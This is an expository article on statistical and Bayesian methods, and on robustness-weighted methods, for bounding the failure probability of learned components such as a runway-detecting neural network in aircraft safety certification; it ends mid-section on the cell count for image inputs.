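# Statistical and Topological Methods for Assessing the Reliability of Learned Components in Safety Certification

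## What a certifier asks of a learned component

In safety certification, an authority decides whether a machine that could kill people may enter service. The maker of an aircraft, a railway signalling system or a reactor submits evidence that dangerous failures will be rare enough, and the authority accepts it or asks for more. Traditionally that evidence concerned hardware, which breaks at rates engineers can measure, and software, which people write line by line against a list of requirements. Machine learning produces learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out, and neither description suits them well. It is difficult to show how rarely such a component fails when it performs a high-criticality function, meaning one whose failure could cause death or the loss of the vehicle or plant.

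A hypothetical aircraft has a camera in its nose. Ten times a second, a neural network receives the latest image and returns the position of the runway, which the autopilot uses to steer. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic steps, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights to fit examples. Engineers trained this one on images in which people had marked the runway, and nobody wrote a rule for what a runway looks like. The figures in this example are round numbers.

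### Severity, probability and assurance level

In aviation, the applicant must work out what would happen to the aircraft, the crew and the passengers if the runway finder went wrong before anyone asks how often it does. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five classes of severity and sets a limit for all but the mildest. The limits apply to the average probability of a failure per flight hour, which is the number of times engineers expect the failure over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

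Each class also has a development assurance level, a letter that sets how rigorously the developer must work. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis prepared with the helicopter maker Leonardo, lists the level for each class from the industry guideline ARP4754B.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
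| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ | D |
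| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The class depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses the output. If the runway finder only draws a box on a display while the pilot sees the runway through the windscreen, a misplaced box might be classed as minor or major. If the network steers an automatic landing in fog, the same error could be catastrophic. Dalla Corte assessed a helicopter runway-alignment aid built around a learned trajectory predictor and assigned it level C.

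The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. According to the FAA, the British authority that certified Concorde in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. It attributed a tenth of them to hazards in the aircraft's systems, so it wanted fewer than one such accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷ limit, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

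The FAA still uses the number, but only for hazards that it calls "statistically controllable", and meeting it is never enough. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the applicant calculates that failure to be. The agency also treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Failures in three copies of the runway finder that process the same image would presumably count as one failure.

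### Why software carries no failure probability

The numerical limits apply to hardware, which, as Dalla Corte explains, is currently the only kind of component that the rules treat as subject to random failure. Pumps wear and circuits burn out, and service records show how often. Code doesn't wear or burn out, but it can contain what engineers call systematic faults, which are present from the first flight and give the same wrong output whenever the same inputs and internal state recur.

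An applicant can check a simple system for systematic faults by testing it exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this is not feasible for complex systems, either because nobody can list all their states or because there would be too many tests. The applicant may then rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the effects of a failure could be, the more of this work the applicant must do. For level A software, for example, people independent of the developers must do the verification. Level A therefore describes how people developed and verified the software, and nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours for it.

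The structure of ordinary code makes this a reasonable bargain. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, a researcher at NASA, describes the process for civil aircraft. Engineers refine each requirement until it becomes what Goodloe calls an actionable specification, one precise enough that anyone can deduce from it what would count as undesired behaviour. Suppose the requirement is to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer turns it into a few lines of code, and a reviewer traces those lines back to the requirement. Code that traces back to no requirement is a sign of unintended behaviour. The most critical software must also pass a coverage test with defined criteria, so testers know when they have finished. Among other things, every decision in the code and every condition inside a decision must take each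 of its possible outcomes. Testers would run the warning code with the aircraft above and below 500 feet, and with the gear up and down.

With the runway finder, the process stalls at the first step because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a runway. The marked images stand in for the missing specification. In Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm". A reviewer cannot trace lines of code to requirements, because the network's behaviour depends on a great many weights, none of which means anything alone. Measuring coverage also helps little. Testers can easily find images that activate every neuron (every unit of the network), but they learn almost nothing from doing so, because a network contains hardly any branching logic. A team could document its data, control every version and bring in independent reviewers, and still deliver a network that misplaces the runway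 at dusk after rain.

The main difficulty is the missing specification, more than learning itself. Goodloe points to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance conventionally, so they can state properties that a learned version must satisfy and test it against them. Perception is the hard case, and it is also where machine learning has the most to offer, because no conventional method performs as well.

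A trained network with frozen weights is as deterministic as the landing-gear warning, but it still has a failure probability because its inputs vary. The images that reach the camera depend on weather, airport and season, and the network will be wrong on some of them. The same holds in principle for handwritten code, but a programmer who finds a bug removes it, whereas training lowers the average error and normally leaves some errors that nobody can fix one by one without disturbing the network's answers elsewhere. Since some errors are expected to remain, the certifier wants to know how many. European guidance on machine learning, which Dalla Corte's thesis tries to satisfy, asks for a conservative estimate of failure probability wherever the safety assessment is quantitative.

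### Error probability, and the inputs behind it

An inference is one run of the network on one input. The error probability per inference, *p*, is the chance that one output, on an input drawn from real use, is wrong in a way that matters for safety:

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[\,|e(x)| > \tau\,\big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *e(x)* is the error in the runway position that the network returns for *x*, and *τ* is the threshold above which an error is dangerous, say five metres to the side. *Q* is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the component will receive in use.

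Dalla Corte estimates *p* by what the thesis calls the exceedance rate, the fraction of test inputs on which the error is larger than *τ*. This fraction equals the failure probability only if the test data are complete and representative, their labels are accurate, the relation between inputs and correct outputs does not drift over time, and *τ* marks the point where an error becomes a failure. The last assumption is hard to meet for the runway finder. An error of five metres matters a great deal just before touchdown and hardly at all five kilometres out, so *τ* would have to shrink as the aircraft descends.

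*Q* differs from the operational design domain, which is the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the operational domain, which covers the whole system, from the operational design domain of the machine-learning part. Developers use the latter to decide which data to collect and what to monitor in service. For the runway finder, it might specify paved runways, daylight and visibility above two kilometres. These are conditions that can occur, with no indication of how often they do.

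How often each condition occurs can matter as much as the range of conditions. Suppose the network errs on 1 image in 100,000 in clear air and on 1 in 1,000 in haze, and both conditions lie inside the design domain. Then *p* is about 2 in 100,000 for an operator who meets haze in 1% of images, and about 2 in 10,000 for one who meets it in 20%. The second operator has about ten times the error rate with the same network and design domain.

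Certification practice limits how far an applicant may rely on such averages. When an aircraft is designed for a particular condition, such as landing in very low visibility, the FAA says the analysis should usually assume that condition with probability 1, although it publishes accepted probabilities for some other conditions, such as strong crosswinds. Under that convention, a runway finder approved for fog would have to meet its limit in fog, however rarely fog occurs.

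A test campaign uses a finite sample of images, so it yields a bound on *p* and a confidence in that bound. Suppose the network processes 3,000 images without a dangerous error. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, the probability of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and it would be lower still for any larger *p*. Engineers may therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. The confidence level describes the test, not the probability that this particular network is good enough. Calculating that probability would require a prior belief about networks of its kind.

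The calculation also multiplies 0.999 by itself 3,000 times, which is valid only if the samples are independent, meaning that the result on one image carries no information about the result on another. At ten images a second, 3,000 consecutive images cover five minutes of flying towards one runway in similar light. If the network processes the first image correctly, it will very likely process the next few hundred correctly too, so the recording is closer to one independent test than to 3,000.

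### From wrong images to failures per hour

The limits are per flight hour, but *p*, the error probability, is per inference. At 10 inferences a second, the network makes 36,000 an hour. A *p* of 1 in 1,000 then gives about 36 wrong outputs an hour, and 1 in 100,000 gives 0.36. If every wrong output caused a catastrophe, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require a *p* of about 3 in 100 trillion.

But a single wrong output seldom makes the system fail. An aircraft on approach at 70 metres a second travels seven metres between one image and the next, so the controls can do little harm before the next image arrives. The software after the network can also compare each position with the last and discard one that jumps. An error that lasts is more dangerous, because a network that mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway may return a smooth, consistent series of wrong positions, and a filter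 that checks for jumps will let them all through.

Dalla Corte proposes a conversion that allows for this. With *N* inferences an hour, the probability *F* of a failure in that hour depends on what it takes to cause one:

- If a single error is enough, *F* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.
- If it takes *k* errors in a row, *F* = (*N*/*k*) · *p*ᵏ.
- If it takes at least *m* errors within a window of *n* outputs, the binomial distribution gives the probability for one window, and multiplying by *N* gives approximately *F*.

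If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and one error is enough, *F* is about 0.30. This is slightly below the 0.36 errors expected per hour because some hours contain more than one error. If the autopilot instead ignores one or two stray positions and follows the third, then *k* = 3 and the formula gives 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, about one-eightieth of the catastrophic limit. The formula counts only separate blocks of three images. Counting runs that begin at any image would triple the result, which would still be far below the limit.

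This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. If errors instead cluster, so that after one wrong image the next is wrong with probability 0.9, and *p* stays at 1 in 100,000, then bursts of errors begin 0.036 times an hour and 81% of them reach a third image. That gives about 0.03 failures an hour, or one every 34 hours. Two networks with the same measured error rate can thus differ by a factor of more than a billion in failures per hour, which is the quantity the certifier cares about. Dalla Corte acknowledges this weakness, listing correlation between consecutive errors among the uncertainties of the helicopter system, and offers the conversion only as a pointer for later work. Dalla Corte also doubts whether limits devised for random hardware failures suit machine learning at all.

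The FAA requires a failure that matters only in one phase of flight to meet the limit in that phase, so the applicant calculates the probability per flight and divides it by one hour, whatever the flight's length. The runway finder, for example, works only during the approach. If the approach lasts three minutes, the finder processes 1,800 images and, with *p* at 1 in 100,000, gets an average of 0.018 wrong per flight. On a six-hour flight, the applicant cannot spread that average over the whole flight and report 0.003 an hour. Faults that persist from flight to flight add to the exposure. If a knock shifts the camera and nobody notices, every approach until the next inspection counts.

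For a function that acts only on demand, the natural unit is the probability of failure per demand. For the runway finder, each landing approach is one demand. A smoke detector in the cargo hold shows how to convert this probability to a rate per flight hour. The FAA's accepted figure for a cargo fire is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, so a detector that misses one fire in a hundred leaves 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected fires per flight hour, provided that its misses are independent of what starts the fires. To state a probability of failure per demand for the runway finder, its developers would need to know how errors cluster within an approach and how the autopilot responds to them, neither of which can be determined from an error rate over shuffled test images.

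Engineers disagree about how to supply the missing evidence, and about whether it is worth trying to quantify the component's reliability. Some would test the component under operating conditions and use the number of failures to bound the failure rate. Others would check how robust the network is around individual inputs and weight the results by how often each kind of input occurs in use. A third group would train lightweight models to predict where the system will fail, so that compute-intensive simulations can be reserved for the rare cases. Advocates of geometric and topological methods want to verify whole regions of inputs, because they claim that checking inputs one at a time runs into a reliability ceiling. Still others would accept a component of modest or uncertain reliability and base the safety case on redundancy, monitoring and disciplined development.

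## The case for statistical testing under operating conditions

The most direct way to learn how often the runway finder errs is to test it on approaches like those it will encounter in service and count the errors. Advocates of statistical testing hold that any claimed failure probability should be based on such a count. Every test must be an independent draw from the operational profile. A team could pick an approach at random, so that airports, hours and weather come up as often as they do in service. The team would then take one image from that approach, compare the network's answer with the runway's surveyed position, and pick another approach.

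Testing under operating conditions requires no theory of what the weights mean and no list of what makes an image hard, because haze that affects a fifth of approaches will turn up in about a fifth of the tests. A network with a billion weights needs no more tests than one with a thousand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which takes autonomous vehicles as its example, argues that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, so evidence from operation matters more than it used to. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends such testing for software at the top safety level, but that the standard also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

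### How many tests a claim needs

The earlier calculation for 3,000 images works for any number of tests. A network with error probability *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A team that wants to claim an error probability below *p* with confidence *C* must run enough tests that a network as bad as *p* would rarely pass them all:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

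This is the zero-failure bound. The 3,000 images were five more than a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs at 95% confidence.

| Claimed error probability | Tests, no failures, 95% | Tests, no failures, 99% | Tests, one failure, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | about 474,000 |
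| Below 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion | about 4.7 billion |

For small *p*, the formula reduces to roughly 3/*p* tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore requires about 50% more tests, while claiming a *p* ten times smaller requires ten times as many.

The last column covers a campaign in which one test fails. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to *k* failures. Its upper limit is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would be just improbable enough:

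$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 1-C$$

One failure in 2,995 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000, and a second raises it to about 2.1 in 1,000. A team can still support the 1 in 1,000 claim after one failure if it planned for one, which takes about 58% more tests. It has to set the plan in advance, because testing until the limit looks good enough invalidates the stated confidence. It also can't retrain the network on the failed image and keep the earlier passes, because retraining produces a different network and the earlier results may not hold for it.

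### The billion-hour objection

The bottom row of the table has dominated this debate since the early 1990s. For a failure rate per hour, the same calculation gives three divided by the rate, so claiming a rate of one in a billion per hour at 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of suffering such a failure in 30 years, which makes the requirement seem sensible. The estimate also implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in those 30 years. Three billion hours is therefore the working life of thirty such fleets, and the certifier wants the evidence before any aircraft enters service.

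Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should believe after watching a system run for *t₀* hours without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion, the probability that the system survives a further *t* hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

If a system has run for a thousand hours without failure, the odds are even that it will run for another thousand without failure. By the same reasoning, even odds of a billion more failure-free hours require a billion already observed.

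They considered whether other evidence could close the gap, such as a development method that had produced an ultra-reliable product every time so far. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, and again with no prior opinion, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one in twelve chance that the new product falls short. Adding a long failure-free test to that record helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

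In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA analyzed software that runs many times a second. Their example system receives ten inputs a second and has a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At that rate, the expected time to the first failure is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would still be 114 years.

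Butler and Finelli then checked whether debugging would reach the required reliability faster. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. Extrapolating that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written versions and taking a vote didn't help either, because engineers would then have to show how rarely the versions fail together. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failures, and an engineer who concludes that the versions fail independently may overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

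Butler and Finelli conceded an exception for functions that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating the same 10⁻⁹ takes 1.3 years of testing. They set such systems aside because these are not usually real-time systems.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure bound to autonomous cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which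 would take about 400 years.

Critics of the calculation ask why it assumes only 100 cars. On a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that a large fleet can show, after years on the road, that a type of car has been safe, but Kalra and Paddock asked whether to allow it on the road in the first place, when no such fleet exists. A certifier of a new aircraft type faces the same question, and Strigini's distinction seems decisive there.

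### What survives the objection

The arithmetic is sound, but it rules out less than people often think. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini mention approvingly, never allowed claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. A test campaign can support that figure at 99% confidence with 46,050 failure-free simulated demands. Kalra and Paddock likewise found that a few million miles of driving could support a claim about injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. If an aircraft function runs throughout the flight and its failure would be classed as major, the limit is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and showing that the function meets it takes about 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could collect those hours in one year with the network running but not controlling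 the aircraft.

Advocates also reply that an assessor usually has evidence about a network before testing it. Engineers have reviewed the training data, measured accuracy on held-out images and perhaps proved some properties of the network. Bayesian updating lets the assessor use this evidence to choose a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of *p*, before the tests. After *n* tests with *k* failures, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each value of *p* by the probability of that result, which is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and rescales the results so that they total 1. From this new distribution, called the posterior, the assessor can calculate the probability that the network meets the target.

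The result then depends heavily on the prior, and assessors rarely have a full distribution in mind. Suppose one is 90% sure that the runway finder errs at most once in 100,000 images, has no further opinion, and wants to claim at most 1 in 10,000. An easy way to complete the prior is to spread the other 10% evenly over every error probability from 1 in 100,000 up to 1. This puts nearly all of that 10% on networks that err more than once in a hundred images, which fail almost at once. After just 1,000 clean tests, the calculation gives 99.99% confidence in the claim, even though the prior looked neutral or slightly pessimistic. The tests have ruled out very unreliable networks, which nobody was worried about, but they are only weak evidence against a network that errs twice in 10,000. A flat prior over the whole range, with no other belief added, is less misleading and gives nearly the same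 answer as the zero-failure bound. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that when failures are rare or absent, uniform priors and a related standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, can make the result dangerously optimistic, because they add assumptions the assessor never justified.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, instead of inventing the rest of the prior. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. The following example applies it to the same assessor and 10,000 failure-free tests.

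1. The assessor writes down the belief (90% that *p* is at most 1 in 100,000) and the claim to support (*p* is at most 1 in 10,000).
2. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 100,000, because that is the network most likely to have failed a test while still meeting the belief. It puts the 10% just above 1 in 10,000, since a network that barely breaks the claim is the hardest for tests to expose.
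3. A network at 1 in 100,000 passes all 10,000 tests with probability 0.905, and one at 1 in 10,000 with probability 0.368.
4. The confidence in the claim is therefore

$$\frac{0.9\times0.905}{0.9\times0.905+0.1\times0.368}\approx 0.957$$

After 1,000 tests the same calculation gives 90.8%, compared with 99.99% when the 10% was spread evenly. Reaching 95% takes about 8,300 tests without a failure, and reaching 99% takes about 26,600. The classical zero-failure bound requires 29,956 and 46,050 tests for the same percentages, although there they describe the test procedure rather than this network. The earlier evidence therefore considerably reduces the testing the team needs, but only because the initial belief was strong. An assessor who is only 50% sure that the network meets the target needs about 51,000 tests to reach 99%, more than the classical bound requires.

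A failure drastically lowers the confidence. The worst prior then puts the 90% at the lowest error probability anyone thinks possible, because a nearly perfect network would almost never have failed. If that floor is 1 in 100 million, one error in 10,000 tests cuts the confidence from 95.7% to about 0.2%. Few engineers would consider that a fair reading of one error, but they can avoid this result only by justifying further beliefs, for example that *p* is unlikely to be that close to zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* finds that the method supports feasible arguments only for certain ranges of required reliability and prior belief.

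### Where the prior comes from

Zhao, Banks and colleagues wanted to connect the assessor's belief to the work that goes into a neural network. Their framework covers a network with frozen weights that acts on separate demands, such as single camera images. They measure the network's generalisation error under the operational profile, so this error is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

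They accept several kinds of partial belief. An assessor may be able to justify an upper limit on the average failure probability, a confidence that it lies below some value, a confidence that it is zero, or a lower limit on the chance of passing a given number of tests. To find support for such beliefs they split the error into three parts, and assign each to a stage of development:

- *Bayes error* is what even the best possible classifier would get wrong, for instance because two people would label the same image differently. Decisions about the problem and the data set determine it.
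- *Approximation error* is the extra error of the best network that the chosen architecture allows.
- *Estimation error* is how far the trained network falls short of that best network.

Good architecture and training could in principle bring the last two to zero. Zhao, Banks and colleagues compare this with conventional software, where careful development gives some confidence that no faults remain. Formal verification of robustness (a proof that small changes to an input don't change the answer) and theorems that bound the generalisation error can each add to the confidence that both are zero. Operational data then raises that confidence through conservative Bayesian inference. If it is still too low, the operator can field the system under restrictions and relax them as evidence accumulates.

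The hard step in the scheme is getting from a verification result to a number like 90%. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who starts without an opinion and relies only on track record would need eight earlier networks from the same process, all of which met the target, to be 90% sure of the ninth. Showing that just one of those networks met a target of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests. Verification could justify the same confidence with less effort, but only if someone has shown how often verified networks turn out to be that reliable. The published theorems also assume independent tests and a constant operational profile, and Zhao, Banks and colleagues list both assumptions as open problems.

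### Disputes about the black box

Both the zero-failure bound and the simplest conservative inference treat the system as a black box with one failure probability. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that the accident risk per mile differs between a quiet motorway and a snowy city, and that the proportion of miles driven in each also changes. He divides the operational design domain into operating conditions and treats both the accident probability in each condition and its share of miles as uncertain. The overall risk is the sum of the risks in each condition, weighted by those shares. He assumes that miles within a condition are interchangeable and that evidence about one condition does not change the estimate for another.

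On examples that he calls contrived, Popov found that driving without an accident can make the model's predictions more pessimistic than they were at the start, and more pessimistic than those of conservative inference. The runway finder shows how this can happen. Suppose its makers expect the error rates used earlier, 1 in 100,000 in clear air and 1 in 1,000 in haze, with haze in 1% of images, or about 2 errors in 100,000 overall. They give their opinion about haze's frequency the weight of 100 earlier images, and their opinion about errors in haze the weight of 1,000. They then test the finder on 1,000 images from separate approaches, and it makes no error, but 200 of the images are hazy. Those 200 images lower the expected error rate in haze only slightly but greatly raise the expected share of haze, so the overall expected error probability rises to about 16 in 100,000. A black-box model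 would have counted 1,000 successes and lowered it.

Popov's result is compatible with the zero-failure bound. If the tests are random draws from the future operational profile, the bound holds however much the risk varies between conditions, because the sample contains each condition in its proper proportion. Popov criticizes the assumption that past and future driving are alike, which he calls strong, difficult to justify and even harder to enforce. The criticism is fair, and it applies more to road mileage than to a planned test campaign. His own model replaces the assumption with many more priors, one for every condition, which also have to be justified.

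Even a careful assessor can go wrong when the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene when it should. In their illustration, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind, but many real logs would show only that four decisions were wrong. They extended conservative inference to cover the missing detail and derived worst-case bounds with and without that detail. They found that an assessor who tries to use the coarse log conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if the model of failure is too simple, even with a pessimistic prior.

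Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) address both the varied inputs and the uncertain prior for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They divide a model's work into domains such as law and coding, and each domain into narrower kinds of task. Results in Python can inform the estimate for C++, but not the one for law. An operational profile gives how often a particular user needs each kind of task, so the same model has a different reliability for a programmer than for a lawyer. They aim to estimate the probability that a given number of upcoming tasks will all succeed.

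An assessor can use a set of priors instead of one and report the range of estimates they produce. In a simplified example with one kind of task, the priors put the average failure rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and each has the weight of ten earlier tasks. After ten tasks without failure, the estimate ranges from 0.05% to 5%, which reflects the lack of evidence but is too wide to be much use. After 1,000 tasks with five failures, it ranges from 0.50% to 0.59%, so the choice of prior hardly matters. Conservative Bayesian inference also uses a set of priors but reports only the worst result. With the full range, the assessor can judge whether more tests or a better-founded prior would help more.

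Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude from experiments on several benchmark data sets that their method describes reliability in a more nuanced and standardised way than existing evaluations. They assume that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session with no memory of the last, and they say that the method does not fit agents, whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Their experiments also rely on benchmarks, which they criticise for ignoring how people use these models in practice. An operational profile can correct how much weight each kind of task receives, but within each kind the tests still use benchmark questions in place of the ones users will ask.

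## The case for weighting robustness checks by expected use

An operational test shows only whether the network classified one image correctly. The network may still misclassify a copy of that image with faint noise added. Advocates of region-by-region assessment argue that a credible failure probability must account for robustness to such small changes, weighted by how often each region of inputs occurs in use.

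*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a reliability assessment model, which estimates failure probability, with stated uncertainty, from evidence about use and robustness. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to images and robots and built templates for safety arguments on it. The two papers share most of their authors, and both compare the method to enlarging the test set. Each labelled image becomes a seed, and testers generate variants around it that should have the same label. Both papers also present the result as a source for the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs.

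The model covers classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. The runway finder returns a position, so the model doesn't cover it. But suppose the same aircraft has a second network that labels each image "clear" or "obstructed", depending on whether anything is standing on the runway.

### Adding up the cells

The assessor divides the input space (the set of all possible images) into cells so small that every image in a cell should have the same label. For each cell *i*, the assessor estimates the probability *qᵢ* that the next image in use falls there, and the share *pᵢ* of the cell that the network misclassifies. The overall error probability is the sum of the products:

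$$p=\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i\,p_i$$

The share *pᵢ* has to refer to the correct label. A network that always answers "clear" is perfectly robust and misses every truck.

Three cells are enough to show how the sum behaves.

| Cell | Share of use | Error probability in the cell | Contribution to *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| B | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| C | 1% | 5 in 100 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
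| All | 100% | | 6.8 in 10,000 |

Cell C accounts for about three quarters of the total. Halving its error rate would lower *p* to 4.3 in 10,000, whereas removing every error from A would lower it only to 5.9. A developer can act on this, but would not see it from a single count of failures unless someone sorted the failures by condition.

Both factors are estimates, so the model also carries their variances through the sum:

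$$V[p]=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(E[p_i]^2\,V[q_i]+E[q_i]^2\,V[p_i]+V[p_i]\,V[q_i]\Big)$$

Suppose the shares of use come from a log of 400 independent approaches, with one image from each, and a computer samples 100,000 variants in every cell. The standard deviation of *p* is then about 2.5 in 10,000. Adding 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate gives an upper bound of about 11.7 in 10,000 at 97.5% confidence. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often cell C occurs. Sampling more variants, which takes only computing time, would hardly tighten the bound, but logging four times as many approaches would roughly halve the margin between the estimate and the bound.

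### How small the cells must be

Each cell must be small enough that all the images in it have the same true label. Zhao and colleagues rely on a 2020 observation by Yang and colleagues. In the image data sets that Yang's group studied, images with different true labels were always at least some distance 2*r* apart, measured by the largest difference in any single pixel. This *r* was three to seven times the radius that robustness studies normally use. A cell smaller than *r* should therefore contain only one true label.

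Nobody knows *r* for a real task, so the assessor estimates it from the closest pair of examples with different labels. That estimate tends to be too large, because adding examples can only lower it. Dong and colleagues suggest monitoring the estimate in service and redrawing the cells if it changes much.

Probably no such distance exists for the runway images. As haze thickens, a grey truck fades until the images with and without it differ by less than the camera's noise. Some cells will then contain images of both kinds, however small the cells are. If the seed in such a cell is labelled "clear", the assessor counts every variant as clear, including those that show the truck, and a network that misses the truck gets credit for a correct answer. The model sets a cell's error probability to 1 if the cell contains labelled examples of both kinds, but this precaution only helps if somebody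 has collected both.

Most cells contain no labelled example. For these, Zhao and colleagues have the network classify random samples from the cell and treat its most common answer as the correct label. They assume that the network does better than guessing in every cell. If it gets 95% of a two-label cell wrong, the most common answer is also wrong, and the cell enters the sum with an error probability of 5% instead of 95%. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong where such failure regions exist, and suggest paying people to label those cells.

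### A trial on 62,500 cells

Zhao and colleagues tried the full method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, a maker of railway technology. Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the two classes could stand for red and green signals. The estimate of *r* was 0.004013, so they chose cells 0.004 wide, giving a 250 × 250 grid. At 0.04 seconds per cell, the assessment takes about 42 minutes.

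They estimated the share of use in each cell with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. Their estimate of *p* was 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. The network's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%.

They attribute the difference to the network's robustness. But they also assume that the data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error directly estimates the same *p*, yet it is nearly four times the upper bound. On a synthetic data set with sparser points, the test error was 8% and the upper bound 0.83%. On one with denser points, the two were much closer, at 0.79% and 0.53%. The labelling rule would produce this pattern, because the network under test labels more cells when the data are sparser.

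The bound is also implausibly tight. The variance formula treats all the estimates as independent, so their errors largely cancel over 62,500 cells. The bumps in the density estimate had a width parameter of 0.2, equal to 50 cells, so the estimates for neighbouring cells come from the same data and their errors are correlated. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice. The published figures also seem to contain an error, since they match the formula only if the listed variance of 0.000004 is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the upper bound should be about 0.88%.

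### Why images are harder

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. MNIST is a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Dividing each pixel's brightness into just two bands gives about 10²³⁶ cells.

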